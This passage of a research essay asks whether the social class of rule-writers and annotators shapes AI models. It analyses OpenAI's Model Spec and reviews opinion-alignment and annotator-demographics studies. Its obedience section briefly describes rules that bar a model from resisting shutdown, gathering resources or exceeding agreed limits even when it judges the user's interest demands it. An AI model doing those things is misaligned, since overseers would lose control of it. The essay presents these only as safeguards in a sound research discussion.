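The rule on refusals follows the same style. OpenAI wants a model that is asked for racist jokes to decline and offer other jokes. It rejects as preachy a refusal that says the model cannot "in good conscience condone racism". Many of the managers Lamont interviewed would have approved of the smoother reply. The workers valued people who said what they meant, so they might have preferred an honest objection.

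But OpenAI also wants its models to speak plainly. They should answer directly, avoid flattery and not tell even white lies. If someone who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model should not assure him that she will. A worker who found managers two-faced would have little reason to object to this guidance.

OpenAI's provision on uncertainty has more to do with accuracy than manners, so it is hard to see a class preference in it. It ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Since hedging improves only a wrong answer, a model should hedge when it may well be wrong and not simply to sound thoughtful.

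Professionals might naturally write a rule that refers people to doctors and lawyers, but people with less education might welcome it too, because they put slightly more weight on authority. In OpenAI's medical example, a user gets dizzy when standing up too quickly. The model should explain the likely cause, a temporary fall in blood pressure, and say when to see a doctor, but it should not give a diagnosis.

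The effects of this rule may depend on income. A lawyer who is told to consult another lawyer can do so, but a cleaner with the same legal problem may have nobody to call, and so loses more if the model holds back. The cleaner may also lose more from confident advice that turns out to be wrong, so it is not clear which rule would best serve people on low incomes.

The fairness provision mainly concerns equal treatment. A model that grades a proof of Pythagoras's theorem should give the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Whether the wealthy should pay more tax is a separate question, and the model should present arguments for both sides. Most of the technology founders in Broockman's survey wanted higher taxes on the rich, but OpenAI does not tell its models to argue for that position.

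OpenAI's rule against hateful content protects groups defined by "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." but does not name social class. Models should refuse to write a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, but they should write one that excludes parents. An advertisement that excludes people without a degree would probably also be allowed, although "etc." leaves some doubt. Authors who are professionals themselves might overlook this kind of exclusion because they rarely face it. But US federal discrimination law does not list social class either, so the authors may have followed familiar legal categories.

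The rule on erotica and gore shows that other pressures can outweigh the authors' preferences. OpenAI reports that many users and business customers supported a "grown-up mode" and says it is exploring one. Customer demand and a liberal view of private conduct both favour allowing erotica for adults, yet the October 2025 rule forbids it in most contexts. Concerns about minors, sexual deepfakes and the company's reputation explain this better than the authors' class does.

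### Obedience

The Model Spec requires a way of working much closer to supervised work, which in Kohn's account teaches people to value obedience, than to professional work. If professional-class authors gave the model their own working values, it would use its own judgment, object to orders it thought wrong and occasionally refuse to carry them out.

OpenAI compares the model to a "conscientious employee" who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. The model must not pursue goals of its own, including avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. It must not act as an "enforcer of laws or morality", so it must not report wrongdoing on its own initiative, though many lawyers and engineers would consider such reporting part of their duty.

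The rules for agents are stricter. An agent must stay within the limits it has agreed with the user, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. Every agreement must include a time when the agent stops working until somebody approves a new agreement. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. It should also ignore any claim that thousands will die unless it reinterprets its rules.

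That last rule is the opposite of a utilitarian judgment about the model's own conduct. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes an earlier version as a "5-level deontological chain of command" with particular rules for safety and performance. This is one reader's description, not a systematic coding, but it fits the text well. In the German study of moral dilemmas, people with higher SES objected slightly less to breaking a rule against harm. Professional authors who followed that tendency would have given the model more room to weigh consequences.

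The comparison is imperfect because much of the chain of command concerns whose orders to follow, not whether to cause harm. OpenAI also lets models weigh consequences when they discuss other people's choices. For example, the model should simply say yes if asked whether it would be okay to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war.

The rules for teenagers also give weight to authority. *Model Release Notes* describes principles under which models should encourage at-risk teenagers to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults, and should refuse to help teenagers hide harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) presents the principles as grounded in developmental science. Parents of any class could want such rules, and those who value obedience might want stricter ones.

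For borderline cases, InstructGPT's instructions also told annotators to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. A good customer assistant is patient and useful, and does not usually tell customers how to live. Under this standard, deference matters more than professional independence. Annotators can still apply their own idea of good service, and a Bangladeshi graduate and an American without a degree might picture quite different assistants.

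Obedience can be reconciled with the class explanation, because people who value independence for themselves may still want obedience from those who work for them. The founders in Broockman's survey, who were socially liberal but wary of unions, may be an example. A manager with these views might want a chatbot that respects users' private choices and does as it is told.

Ranking businesses above users also fits this pattern. A business can limit what the model discusses or have it deny knowing which company's model it is based on. OpenAI says it trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". This trust in competition would appeal to founders who thought it fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. It also resembles the customer-centred reasoning that Roberts and Zarrin found among people who build and sell AI agents.

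This version of the class explanation is very hard to test. If permissive advice reflects what professionals want for themselves, and strict obedience reflects what they want from subordinates, almost any rule would count as evidence of professional values. Anyone who makes the claim should say beforehand whether they expect the model to resemble a professional or a professional's employee.

Safety is a simpler explanation for the obedience rules. A model that resists shutdown or decides for itself when to break its limits could do great damage, whatever the social background of the people who wrote its rules. OpenAI gives another reason in its account of the Model Spec. Training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which the company wants to avoid.

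Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* argues that qualities are good candidates for a specification if they help people predict how a model will behave and judge whether it suits their purpose. Ideally, readers should be able to understand each part without reading the rest or knowing any philosophy. Simple rules meet this standard better than an instruction to weigh every consequence, and they may especially help people with little schooling.

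### From the text to its authors

A rule that matches professional values can have other causes. One of OpenAI's three stated goals for the Model Spec is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". That goal alone could explain the referrals to doctors, the limits on erotica and perhaps the reluctance to take sides.

A rule that nearly any company would want is weak evidence of its authors' class, even if it matches that class's values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that professional-class authors following their own values would write a rule against preachy refusals 90% of the time, and that a company guided only by its customers would do so 80% of the time. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, finding the rule would raise the probability of the class explanation from 50% to only 53%. Several such rules together would also be weak evidence if they all followed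 from one decision to avoid annoying customers.

The document's history also favours explanations other than class. OpenAI says that most changes come from public feedback, problems that staff notice, new policies, and new products or abilities. *Model Release Notes* supports this. In September 2025, the company added rules for agents and revised other passages partly in response to public input. The next month, it expanded the guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a rule against encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. New products and risks to users are enough to explain these changes, though class could still have influenced how staff interpreted the feedback or worded the rules.

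To find out whether class made a difference, researchers could ask teams from different classes to write rules for the same product, with the same legal advice and customers. The published text includes only the provisions OpenAI chose, so researchers could also study the company's drafts to see who proposed each provision, what the alternatives were and why the company rejected them.

Even without the drafts, some passages reveal more than others about who wrote them. Almost any developer would want a model that accepts shutdown, so that rule reveals little. The small decisions in the examples are more informative, such as treating erotica as a question with one answer or assuming that users want self-actualization. Law and safety don't determine those decisions, and people from another class might have made them differently.

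## Measurements of which groups' opinions language models match

Researchers can give a model survey questions that people have also answered, then compare its answers with those of rich and poor people, or of people with and without degrees. This tests the finished model rather than the specification its developer wrote.

The prompt determines what the comparison measures. Asking a model whether the family that ate its dog did wrong gets the model's default answer. Asking what percentage of people would call it wrong tests the model's knowledge of public opinion, and telling the model to answer as a cleaner who left school at 16 tests its skill at imitation. A model that imitates the cleaner perfectly could still give a lawyer's answer by default. Default answers are the best evidence of whose opinions ordinary users encounter, because few users ask a chatbot to answer as someone else.

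### The opinion-match score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, developed a score for opinion match that later researchers have reused. They give a model a multiple-choice question, record the probability it assigns to each option, and compare these probabilities with the share of a group that chose each option. They measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2, so "a lot" counts as closer to "some" than to "not at all". For a question with N options:

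opinion match = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

The distance is largest, at N − 1, when the whole group picks the first option and the model always picks the last. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers average it over all questions.

Suppose a survey asks how much people trust doctors, and 40% of a group answer "a lot", 30% "some", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model gives each option a probability of 25%. The easiest way to find the distance is to compare running totals. After the first, second and third options, the group's totals are 40%, 70% and 90%, and the model's are 25%, 50% and 75%. The gaps of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 add up to 0.50, so the match is 1 − 0.50/3, or about 0.83.

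A model that always answered "a lot" would score only 0.67 with this group, even though "a lot" is the group's most common answer. A model scores higher when it reproduces the disagreement within a group, and one that picks answers at random can score quite high.

### Income and education in nine early models

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's American surveys, on subjects such as guns, health, privacy and inequality. They compared the default answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Four were base models, which had only been pretrained, and five had been trained further using human feedback. All nine models are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

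The table shows the match for four of the OpenAI models, with davinci as the base model.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |

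The base model matched the opinions of poorer and less educated people better, while text-davinci-003 matched those of richer and more educated people better. This reversal is the most direct evidence that a model's default opinions can lean towards those of a higher class.

The income gap in text-davinci-003 is small, at 0.016, which is equivalent to moving about 5% of the answers to a four-option question by one option. The education gap is twice as large, at 0.032. The political gap is larger than either, at 0.060. The model scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people.

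The newer text-davinci-003 also matched every group's opinions less closely than davinci did. The score dropped by 0.069 for people earning $100,000 or more and by 0.109 for those earning under $30,000. Santurkar and colleagues compare the mismatch between most of the models and the public to the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

Human feedback didn't always produce the reversal. The reversal appeared in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 but not in text-davinci-001 or a smaller tuned OpenAI model. It was also absent from AI21's tuned model, which scored 0.813 with the poorest group and 0.790 with the richest.

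The groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the annotators in the InstructGPT survey, most of whom had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that the models learned the annotators' opinions, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models or said who rated it.

Few of the questions concern the moral issues on which classes differ most. Four are about abortion, ten are about sexuality, and none resembles the story of the dog. The average could therefore hide a different pattern on moral questions. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall but matched conservatives best on religion. The lean towards educated people was more consistent, appearing across most topics in the models trained with human feedback.

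### Models that give only one answer

The reversal might partly reflect how concentrated the models' answers were rather than which way they leaned. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. On a question about Joe Biden, it put more than 99% on approving of him, which no real group of Democrats would match.

For example, this could produce a class difference if poorer people disagreed with one another more than richer people do on the earlier question about doctors.

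| Answers from "a lot" to "not at all" | Match with a model that spreads its answers evenly | Match with a model that always says "a lot" |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer group: 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Richer group: 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.63 | 0.87 |

"A lot" is the most common answer in both groups. The first model matches the poorer group better and the second matches the richer group better, but neither match reflects support for one group's position against the other's. If poorer and less educated Americans give more varied answers, that could explain some of the reversal in which group the models match better.

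This is more plausible given that ada scored highest of the nine models with the poorest group, at 0.833. Ada is a base model with about one five-hundredth as many parameters as davinci. Such a weak model probably scored well because it spread its answers widely, not because it captured poor people's opinions best.

This explanation can't be complete, at least for politics. Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models with each political group's most common answers, which removes the advantage of spread-out answers, and found that text-davinci-003 came close to the typical answers of liberals and moderates. The same comparison for income and education would show how much of the class reversal is a real difference in opinion.

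### What models think "people" believe

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used the same score on 15 newer models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Qwen. Their results by education, income and employment do not update the 2023 findings, because the prompt asked what percentage of people would choose each answer. The models were estimating public opinion rather than giving their default answers or imitating anyone. The results therefore show whose opinions are closest to the models' estimates of what people in general believe.

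The table gives averages for five of the models, converted to the scale from 0 to 1. Education levels range from less than high school to postgraduate in the Pew survey, from primary school to higher education in the Wellcome survey, and from early childhood education to a doctorate in the World Values Survey.

| Survey | Lowest income | Highest income | Lowest education | Highest education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
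| Pew (United States) | 0.849 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.834 |
| Wellcome (science and health, worldwide) | 0.816 | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.847 |
| World Values Survey | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.782 | 0.731 |

The models' estimates do not lean consistently toward any class. In the American survey, they were closer to poor people's answers than to rich people's, but slightly closer to educated people's answers than to less educated people's. In the World Values Survey, which covers moral questions more directly than the other surveys, the estimates were closest to the answers of people with the least schooling.

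The largest gap favouring a higher class is by education in the Wellcome survey, but differences between countries may explain much of it. People with only a primary education are more common in poorer countries, and the models' estimates fitted Western Europe (0.863) much better than Central Africa (0.697).

The evidence is also thin. Kambhatla and colleagues used 92 questions and kept only about a tenth of them for these tests, which left four to six examples for each group. They found few significant differences at this level of detail.

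Even a clear result would be weak evidence of a model's own leanings. A model could know exactly how many Americans think that eating a dead pet is wrong and still tell every user that doing so is a private matter. Knowing what most people think might also help it treat minority views fairly.

### Imitating poorer people and manual workers

A model that could express the views of any class on request would give users some protection against a biased default. Santurkar and colleagues tested this ability by asking models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, counting the best of three prompts for each question. Most models matched a group's opinions somewhat better when imitating it, but they still matched some groups better than others. The model text-davinci-003 scored 0.740 when imitating people earning $100,000 or more and 0.733 when imitating people earning under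 $30,000. The base model davinci scored much higher for both groups, with 0.841 for the higher earners and 0.873 for the lower earners.

Newer models still don't imitate groups reliably. Kambhatla and colleagues told models to imagine having a particular income, religion or other characteristic. When the models picked single answers to a repeated question, the average match was 0.64 with or without this instruction. When Claude 3.5 estimated how named groups of Americans would answer, its match was 0.92, but this fell to 0.80 when it had to reason step by step first. On a question about knowledge of science, for example, a model reasoned that men report more confidence than women and then exaggerated the difference. Somebody who asks for "a working-class view" may likewise get an exaggerated version of it.

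Manual workers rarely appear as a separate group in this research, but they do in *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). *AlignSurvey* tests whether models can predict people's answers from a profile that includes their occupation, education and income. In the main questionnaire, Chinese residents answer questions about their county, such as whether its economy is growing, its hospitals are good and its society is fair. GPT-4o predicted 47% of the answers correctly, while smaller models that the researchers trained on survey data reached 55% to 56%.

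Lin and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Claude did worse on less advantaged groups, and that their own training greatly improved predictions for manual workers. They chart the results for manual workers but give no figures. The claim is plausible for this group, which supplied 482 of about 6,000 records. It is much weaker for some of the other groups they highlight, because only ten records came from self-employed people and four from unemployed people.

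These results measure how accurately models predict people's opinions, mostly about public services. A model that often mispredicts a factory worker's opinion of the local hospital doesn't necessarily give answers that match a manager's moral views. Its training data might just contain less text written by factory workers.

Models are also poor at working out a speaker's class. In another of the tests, GPT-4o read parts of interviews and guessed the speaker's education correctly 34% of the time. It got the income bracket right 12% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. A chatbot that tried to adjust its moral advice to each user's class would often get the class wrong.

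### Income, style and dialect

Models can treat users of different classes differently without favouring any class's moral views. Three studies from 2026 examined this difference in treatment, and none involved asking models for moral judgments.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for prejudice about users' ability. They gave three small open models 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations and added a remark about the user, such as that the user had a high or low income. They then measured the reading level of the answers from word length, sentence length and how common the words were.

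They also measured how strongly the model represented the user as an expert. They recorded the model's internal activity for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the activity for sentences typical of a beginner. The difference gave them a direction for expertise, and they measured how far each prompt moved the model along it. When they artificially pushed a model further in that direction, its answers became harder to read, so the direction affects what the model writes.

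Mentioning the user's race or gender changed this internal measure but had little effect on reading level, whereas mentioning income changed both. One of the three models rated low-income users as relatively expert, so the models were not always biased against poor users. Also mentioning the user's occupation generally narrowed the differences in reading level. Because the models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, much larger commercial models may behave differently.

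Judging users' understanding by their income is a form of prejudice, because income doesn't show whether a nurse or a programmer understands a question about their own work. But it needn't change the values in an answer. A model could explain both sides of the euthanasia debate in short words to one user and long words to another without favouring either side.

In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied writing style. They collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from lower- and upper-status communities and had four models continue each text from its first 25 words. They then compared the continuations with the originals on 94 features, such as word length and pronoun use.

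The models, which included GPT-5, adapted only slightly. They picked up some differences, such as the more frequent pronouns and adverbs in lower-status writing. When the prompt named the writer's status, the models exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than real lower-status writers and longer words than real upper-status writers. They also tended to copy upper-status style better, especially when they had more text.

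Bassignana and colleagues inferred class from the topics of Reddit communities, treating those about topics such as poverty and frugality as lower-status and those about hobbies such as golf and sailing as upper-status. They had no information on anyone's education or income. Many well-off people enjoy being frugal, which would make the two groups less distinct. The two sets of posts were very similar in reading difficulty, at US school grade levels of 7.0 and 7.2.

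Failing to copy a user's style can affect the impression a chatbot gives, although it isn't a moral bias. Many of the working-class men Lamont interviewed distrusted polished manners. A model that answers plain speech in a professional tone might strike them as condescending, even if they agreed with its advice.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) mainly compared how well models performed in Standard American English and African American English, using tasks in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning that had the same meaning in both. Every family of models did worse in African American English, including OpenAI's, which was represented by GPT-5.5. Dialect indicates class even less reliably than hobbies do, because African American English is associated first with ethnicity, and its speakers include professionals. Users who get more wrong answers because of how they write have a serious complaint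 about unequal service, but not about whose morals the model follows.

Researchers could test whether these differences extend to moral values by telling a model about the family that ate its dog, in several dialects or as users with different incomes, and checking whether its verdict changes. The model might be more likely to condemn the meal, or to explain at length why no one was harmed, when the user seems poor. Either would be a class difference in the moral content of its answers, which reading levels and test scores don't measure.

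### Annotators or pretraining?

A lean towards educated opinion could come from a model's annotators or from its pretraining text, and the history of OpenAI's models leaves both possible. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because text-davinci-003 was an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built on a different base model, code-davinci-002. Santurkar and colleagues did not test that base model, which might already have matched educated people better. If so, the annotators would have had little to do with the reversal.

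The timing is also evidence that the reward model wasn't the only cause. The reversal first appeared in text-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues list as trained on human-written answers, not reward model scores. It grew in text-davinci-003, so later training may have strengthened it. But this sequence doesn't show whether the reversal came from the opinions of the people who wrote the answers, the new base model, or a change in how firmly the model answered.

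Reward models could also retain opinions from pretraining, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. Where annotators' rankings provide little information, as may happen on moral questions, the reward model may rely on associations from pretraining. Two companies could then use the same annotators and get reward models with different preferences.

Elle's work on dialect gives some evidence that biases can arise at several stages. One experiment compared how different documents would change a model during pretraining. The changes from two versions of the same text, one in each dialect, differed more in direction than the changes from two unrelated texts in standard English. The model was apparently learning different things from the same content.

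Elle also found that reward models have inconsistent preferences about dialect. When scoring isolated words, they rated those found only in African American English higher than those found only in standard English. In full passages of reasoning, they often penalized the dialect, though this varied by model and task. Annotators' dislike of the dialect alone would not easily explain both results.

This does not show that reward models inherit moral values from pretraining. Dialect is a matter of form, and the experiments did not trace any particular preference in a reward model back to its pretraining. A more direct test would train several base models into reward models on the same rankings and compare their scores for replies to moral questions, since any differences could not come from the annotators.

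Later training also appears to strongly affect how closely a model matches public opinion. Kambhatla and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model available at every stage of its training. The match between its estimates of public opinion and Americans' opinions fell from 0.82 after pretraining to 0.69 after training on example answers and 0.65 in the final version. Its match with global opinion, measured on the World Values Survey, rose slightly from 0.85 to 0.87 after training on example answers and stayed there in the final version. These figures are averages over all groups, so they don't show whether training changed any class differences.

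All four base models in the 2023 study matched the least educated group best, though one might expect them to match educated people best if educated people write more of what ends up online. The models' widely spread answers could also explain this, but the result does not support the idea that pretraining alone produces a professional outlook.

### Survey answers and ordinary conversation

Opinion match would matter most if a model's survey answers predicted what it tells users. Santurkar and colleagues call this an open question. They cite other research in which models leaned towards liberal views outside this kind of survey, but they don't think it settles whether survey results generally carry over to other settings.

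A model's survey answers probably differ from what it tells users. A survey leaves a model little room to avoid taking a side, and some of the models trained with human feedback refused to answer only 1% to 2% of the time. A model that follows OpenAI's rule on viewpoints could choose "not wrong" from a list of options and still tell a user that customs differ. Any lean the survey detected would then show only slightly in the reply, through the order of the viewpoints or the words used for each.

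Conversely, a model might divide its survey answers evenly but still take a side by offering a second viewpoint on some questions and not others, as in OpenAI's sample answers on erotica and euthanasia. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal this.

Scores can change considerably with the survey format. On the Wellcome questions, Mistral Large scored 0.72 when Kambhatla and colleagues repeated one wording five times, and 0.62 when they used five different wordings. That difference is several times the income gap in text-davinci-003. But a change of wording could shift the scores for all classes equally, without changing the gap between them. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options or added instructions, the scores changed a little, but the models still tended to match the same groups.

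A direct test would give one model the same moral questions in a survey and in conversation. For the dog story, researchers would record whether the model chose "wrong" or "not wrong", then have it reply to users who told the story in their own words and asked for its opinion. Readers from different classes, who had not seen the survey answers, would judge whether each reply approved of the family, condemned it or took no side. If the two sets of results agreed across a few hundred moral questions, researchers could use the cheaper survey in place of conversations. If they disagreed, the replies would be better evidence, since they are what users read.

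## Trials that change who rates the answers or advises on the rules

Comparing a finished model with survey answers can't show whether different annotators would have produced a different model. Several research teams have studied parts of that question more directly. Some had people of different backgrounds rate the same texts, and one trained separate models on each group's ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked roughly a thousand members of the public how a model should behave. Hardly any of this work compared people by class, although some of the data would allow it.

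### Education and ratings of the same texts

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens describe POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. The sample matched the US population on sex, age and race, but not on education. Some participants rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and others rated how polite office emails were, imagining that a colleague had sent them. A third group searched a short passage for answers to questions, and a fourth rewrote emails to make them more polite.

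The table compares people with degrees to people with a high school education, after adjusting for age, gender and race. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

| Task | Annotators | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of comments (1 to 5) | 262 | −0.015 | +0.052 |
| Politeness of emails (1 to 5) | 506 | −0.145* | −0.135* |
| Accuracy in finding answers (0 to 1) | 459 | +0.027 | +0.060* |

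Educated people gave lower politeness ratings. The gap was small but not trivial. When participants deliberately rewrote emails to sound polite, scores rose by only 0.8 points, and the education gap was a little under a fifth of that. Graduates who rank chatbot replies might therefore mark down some that other people find polite enough. Education made no clear difference to ratings of offensiveness, which are closer to moral judgments.

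The accuracy result concerns skill, not values, but it could still affect who becomes an annotator. A company that screens applicants with reading tests will tend to hire people with more education, even if it never asks about degrees.

All these figures have a statistical problem. Each person rated about 50 comments or emails, and the analysis treated the 50 ratings as separate evidence. One graduate who finds everything rude contributes 50 harsh ratings, which can look like strong evidence about graduates. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the offensiveness ratings and gave each annotator a personal baseline. No trait then predicted the ratings on its own, not even race or age, which had seemed to matter. Maurer and colleagues list occupation among the traits recorded in POPQUORN and say they used all of them. They got the same result for a hate speech dataset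 that records annotators' education and income.

They did not reanalyse the politeness ratings. Suppose a fifth of the variation left after accounting for differences between emails came from some people being habitually stricter than others. The original standard errors would then be a little over three times too small, and the gap for college graduates would fall from more than nine standard errors to about 2.9, which is still significant. So the politeness result may well be real.

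The failure to detect an effect on offensiveness is weaker evidence of no class difference than it may seem. With 262 annotators split evenly between two classes, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the classes of about 0.35 standard deviations in people's average ratings. It would usually miss a gap of 0.18, roughly the size of the education difference in the authority foundation. Maurer and colleagues also used a method designed to discount small effects.

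Their results for D3CODE, a larger international dataset on toxic comments, suggest that class may matter in some countries and not others. Self-rated socioeconomic status was related to the ratings differently in Egypt and China than in the United States. But the only trait that predicted ratings on its own in both halves of the dataset's annotators was the weight they gave to care, one of the moral foundations. A developer that wants a range of moral views might do better to ask annotators about their morals than to recruit them by class.

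### Who chooses the model

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked participants to discuss controversial subjects in some conversations, their own values in others, and anything they liked in the rest. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

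Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and answers spread across the scale. They tended to rate replies lower when a model said that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions, and to rate refusals lower still. This is some reason to doubt that people of any class want a chatbot to stay neutral about everything. However, these features, together with length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

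Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving different groups the power to choose a model for everyone. They drew samples of participants, found each sample's favourite model, and checked how highly other people had rated it. When only men chose, other participants tended to be less satisfied. When 100 white Americans chose, satisfaction was higher across the whole American sample but lower among people who were not white. Samples of ten people were more likely than samples of a hundred to pick a model that others disliked. Even the most popular model in the American sample came first only 45% of the time when people compared it with three others.

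The same simulation could let only graduates choose the model and measure how satisfied everyone else is with it. Kirk and colleagues ran it with groups defined by sex, ethnicity and age. They recorded education, but left it out of this simulation and their main analysis of what people talk about. They also recorded whether people had a job, but not what the job was, so the dataset can't show whether electricians and lawyers prefer different models.

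### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate an unfiltered model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person judged five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

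The researchers trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first building a reward model. GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows how much each choice changed those scores, in percentage points.

| Choice compared | Quality scored | Difference |
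|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +5.0 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +4.7 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −3.4 |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-way choice | Toxicity | −4.4 |
| Keeping every rating instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −8.4 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, another training method | Toxicity | −13.9 |

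These results show that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, at least when one group supplies all the ratings. Oddly, models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness, although these participants had rated the original answers as *more* emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had. One possible reason is that training on generous ratings changes a model less. Another is that GPT-4o mini's scores for emotional awareness are closer to white liberals' standards. Ali and colleagues report that its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but the experts may share those standards. A trial that compared classes would have the same problem if the judge, human or machine, applied a professional's standard of what a sensitive answer sounds like.

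Ali and colleagues did not test class, since they collected gender, age, ethnicity, country and politics, but not education, income or occupation. Class could still have an effect through politics, though probably a small one. As an illustration, assume that 60% of graduates and 45% of other people are liberal, and that everyone else is conservative. If the effect of politics is proportional to the share of liberals, replacing an all-graduate team with people without degrees would change emotional awareness by 15% of the 5.0-point effect of politics, or 0.75 points. This estimate excludes any effect of class apart from politics.

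How researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than whether the ratings came from men or women. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no training, while a majority vote reduced it by 15.8. The extra training examples gained by keeping every rating can't easily explain the whole advantage, because averaging the ratings of each answer reduced toxicity by 22.9 points. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9 points, but this left little data because raters disagreed in about 85% of cases.

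A developer could therefore recruit a varied team and then lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote. This matters for class because graduates have usually been the majority of raters. However, the outcome measured here was toxicity, and a less toxic model does not necessarily express the outvoted raters' beliefs better.

### A thousand people and the Model Spec

When the public is consulted on the rules themselves, participants advise a company that still makes the decisions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an August 2025 trial with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the company's specification, the Model Spec. They each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

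People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed some and rejected others. It notes, for example, that people judged erotica without having to consider children's safety, which suggests that at least some of them wanted looser rules than the company did.

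The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. More importantly, the model that applied the specification had already been trained on data about human preferences. Its rankings might agree with people's because of that training, not because the rules match their values. This could be tested by having the model rank the answers without the Model Spec, or with a deliberately unpopular set of rules. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be weak evidence that the specification matches people's values.

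Participants had to be able to read English, though they could write their explanations in their own language. In countries such as Mexico, Chile or Japan, the English requirement probably selects people with more schooling and may leave out most manual workers. OpenAI acknowledges that it introduced selection bias.

Researchers also chose the prompts in advance, and a model wrote the answers to represent a range of realistic opinions. Participants could prefer one answer to another but could not raise a subject the researchers had overlooked. The trial could not detect a class difference over harmless offences, such as a family eating its dog, unless a prompt concerned one. Even with such a prompt, a participant who wanted an answer condemning the family could only choose the least bad of the four if none did so.

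An average can also hide a disagreement between classes. Suppose 80% of participants have degrees and agree with the model 82% of the time, while the rest agree 72% of the time. The overall figure would be 80%. OpenAI focused on preferences that people shared and left disagreement among participants to later research.

### What gets lost in a short list

The participants also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released these criteria in two versions in *CoVal* (January 2026). The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

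Their examples show how this happens. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list asks for Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, and for a discussion of its effects on gender equality. Only the second request is in the core list. In another example, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core list requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones and to avoid personal opinions. A religious parent might see a conflict between those two requirements that many educated people would not.

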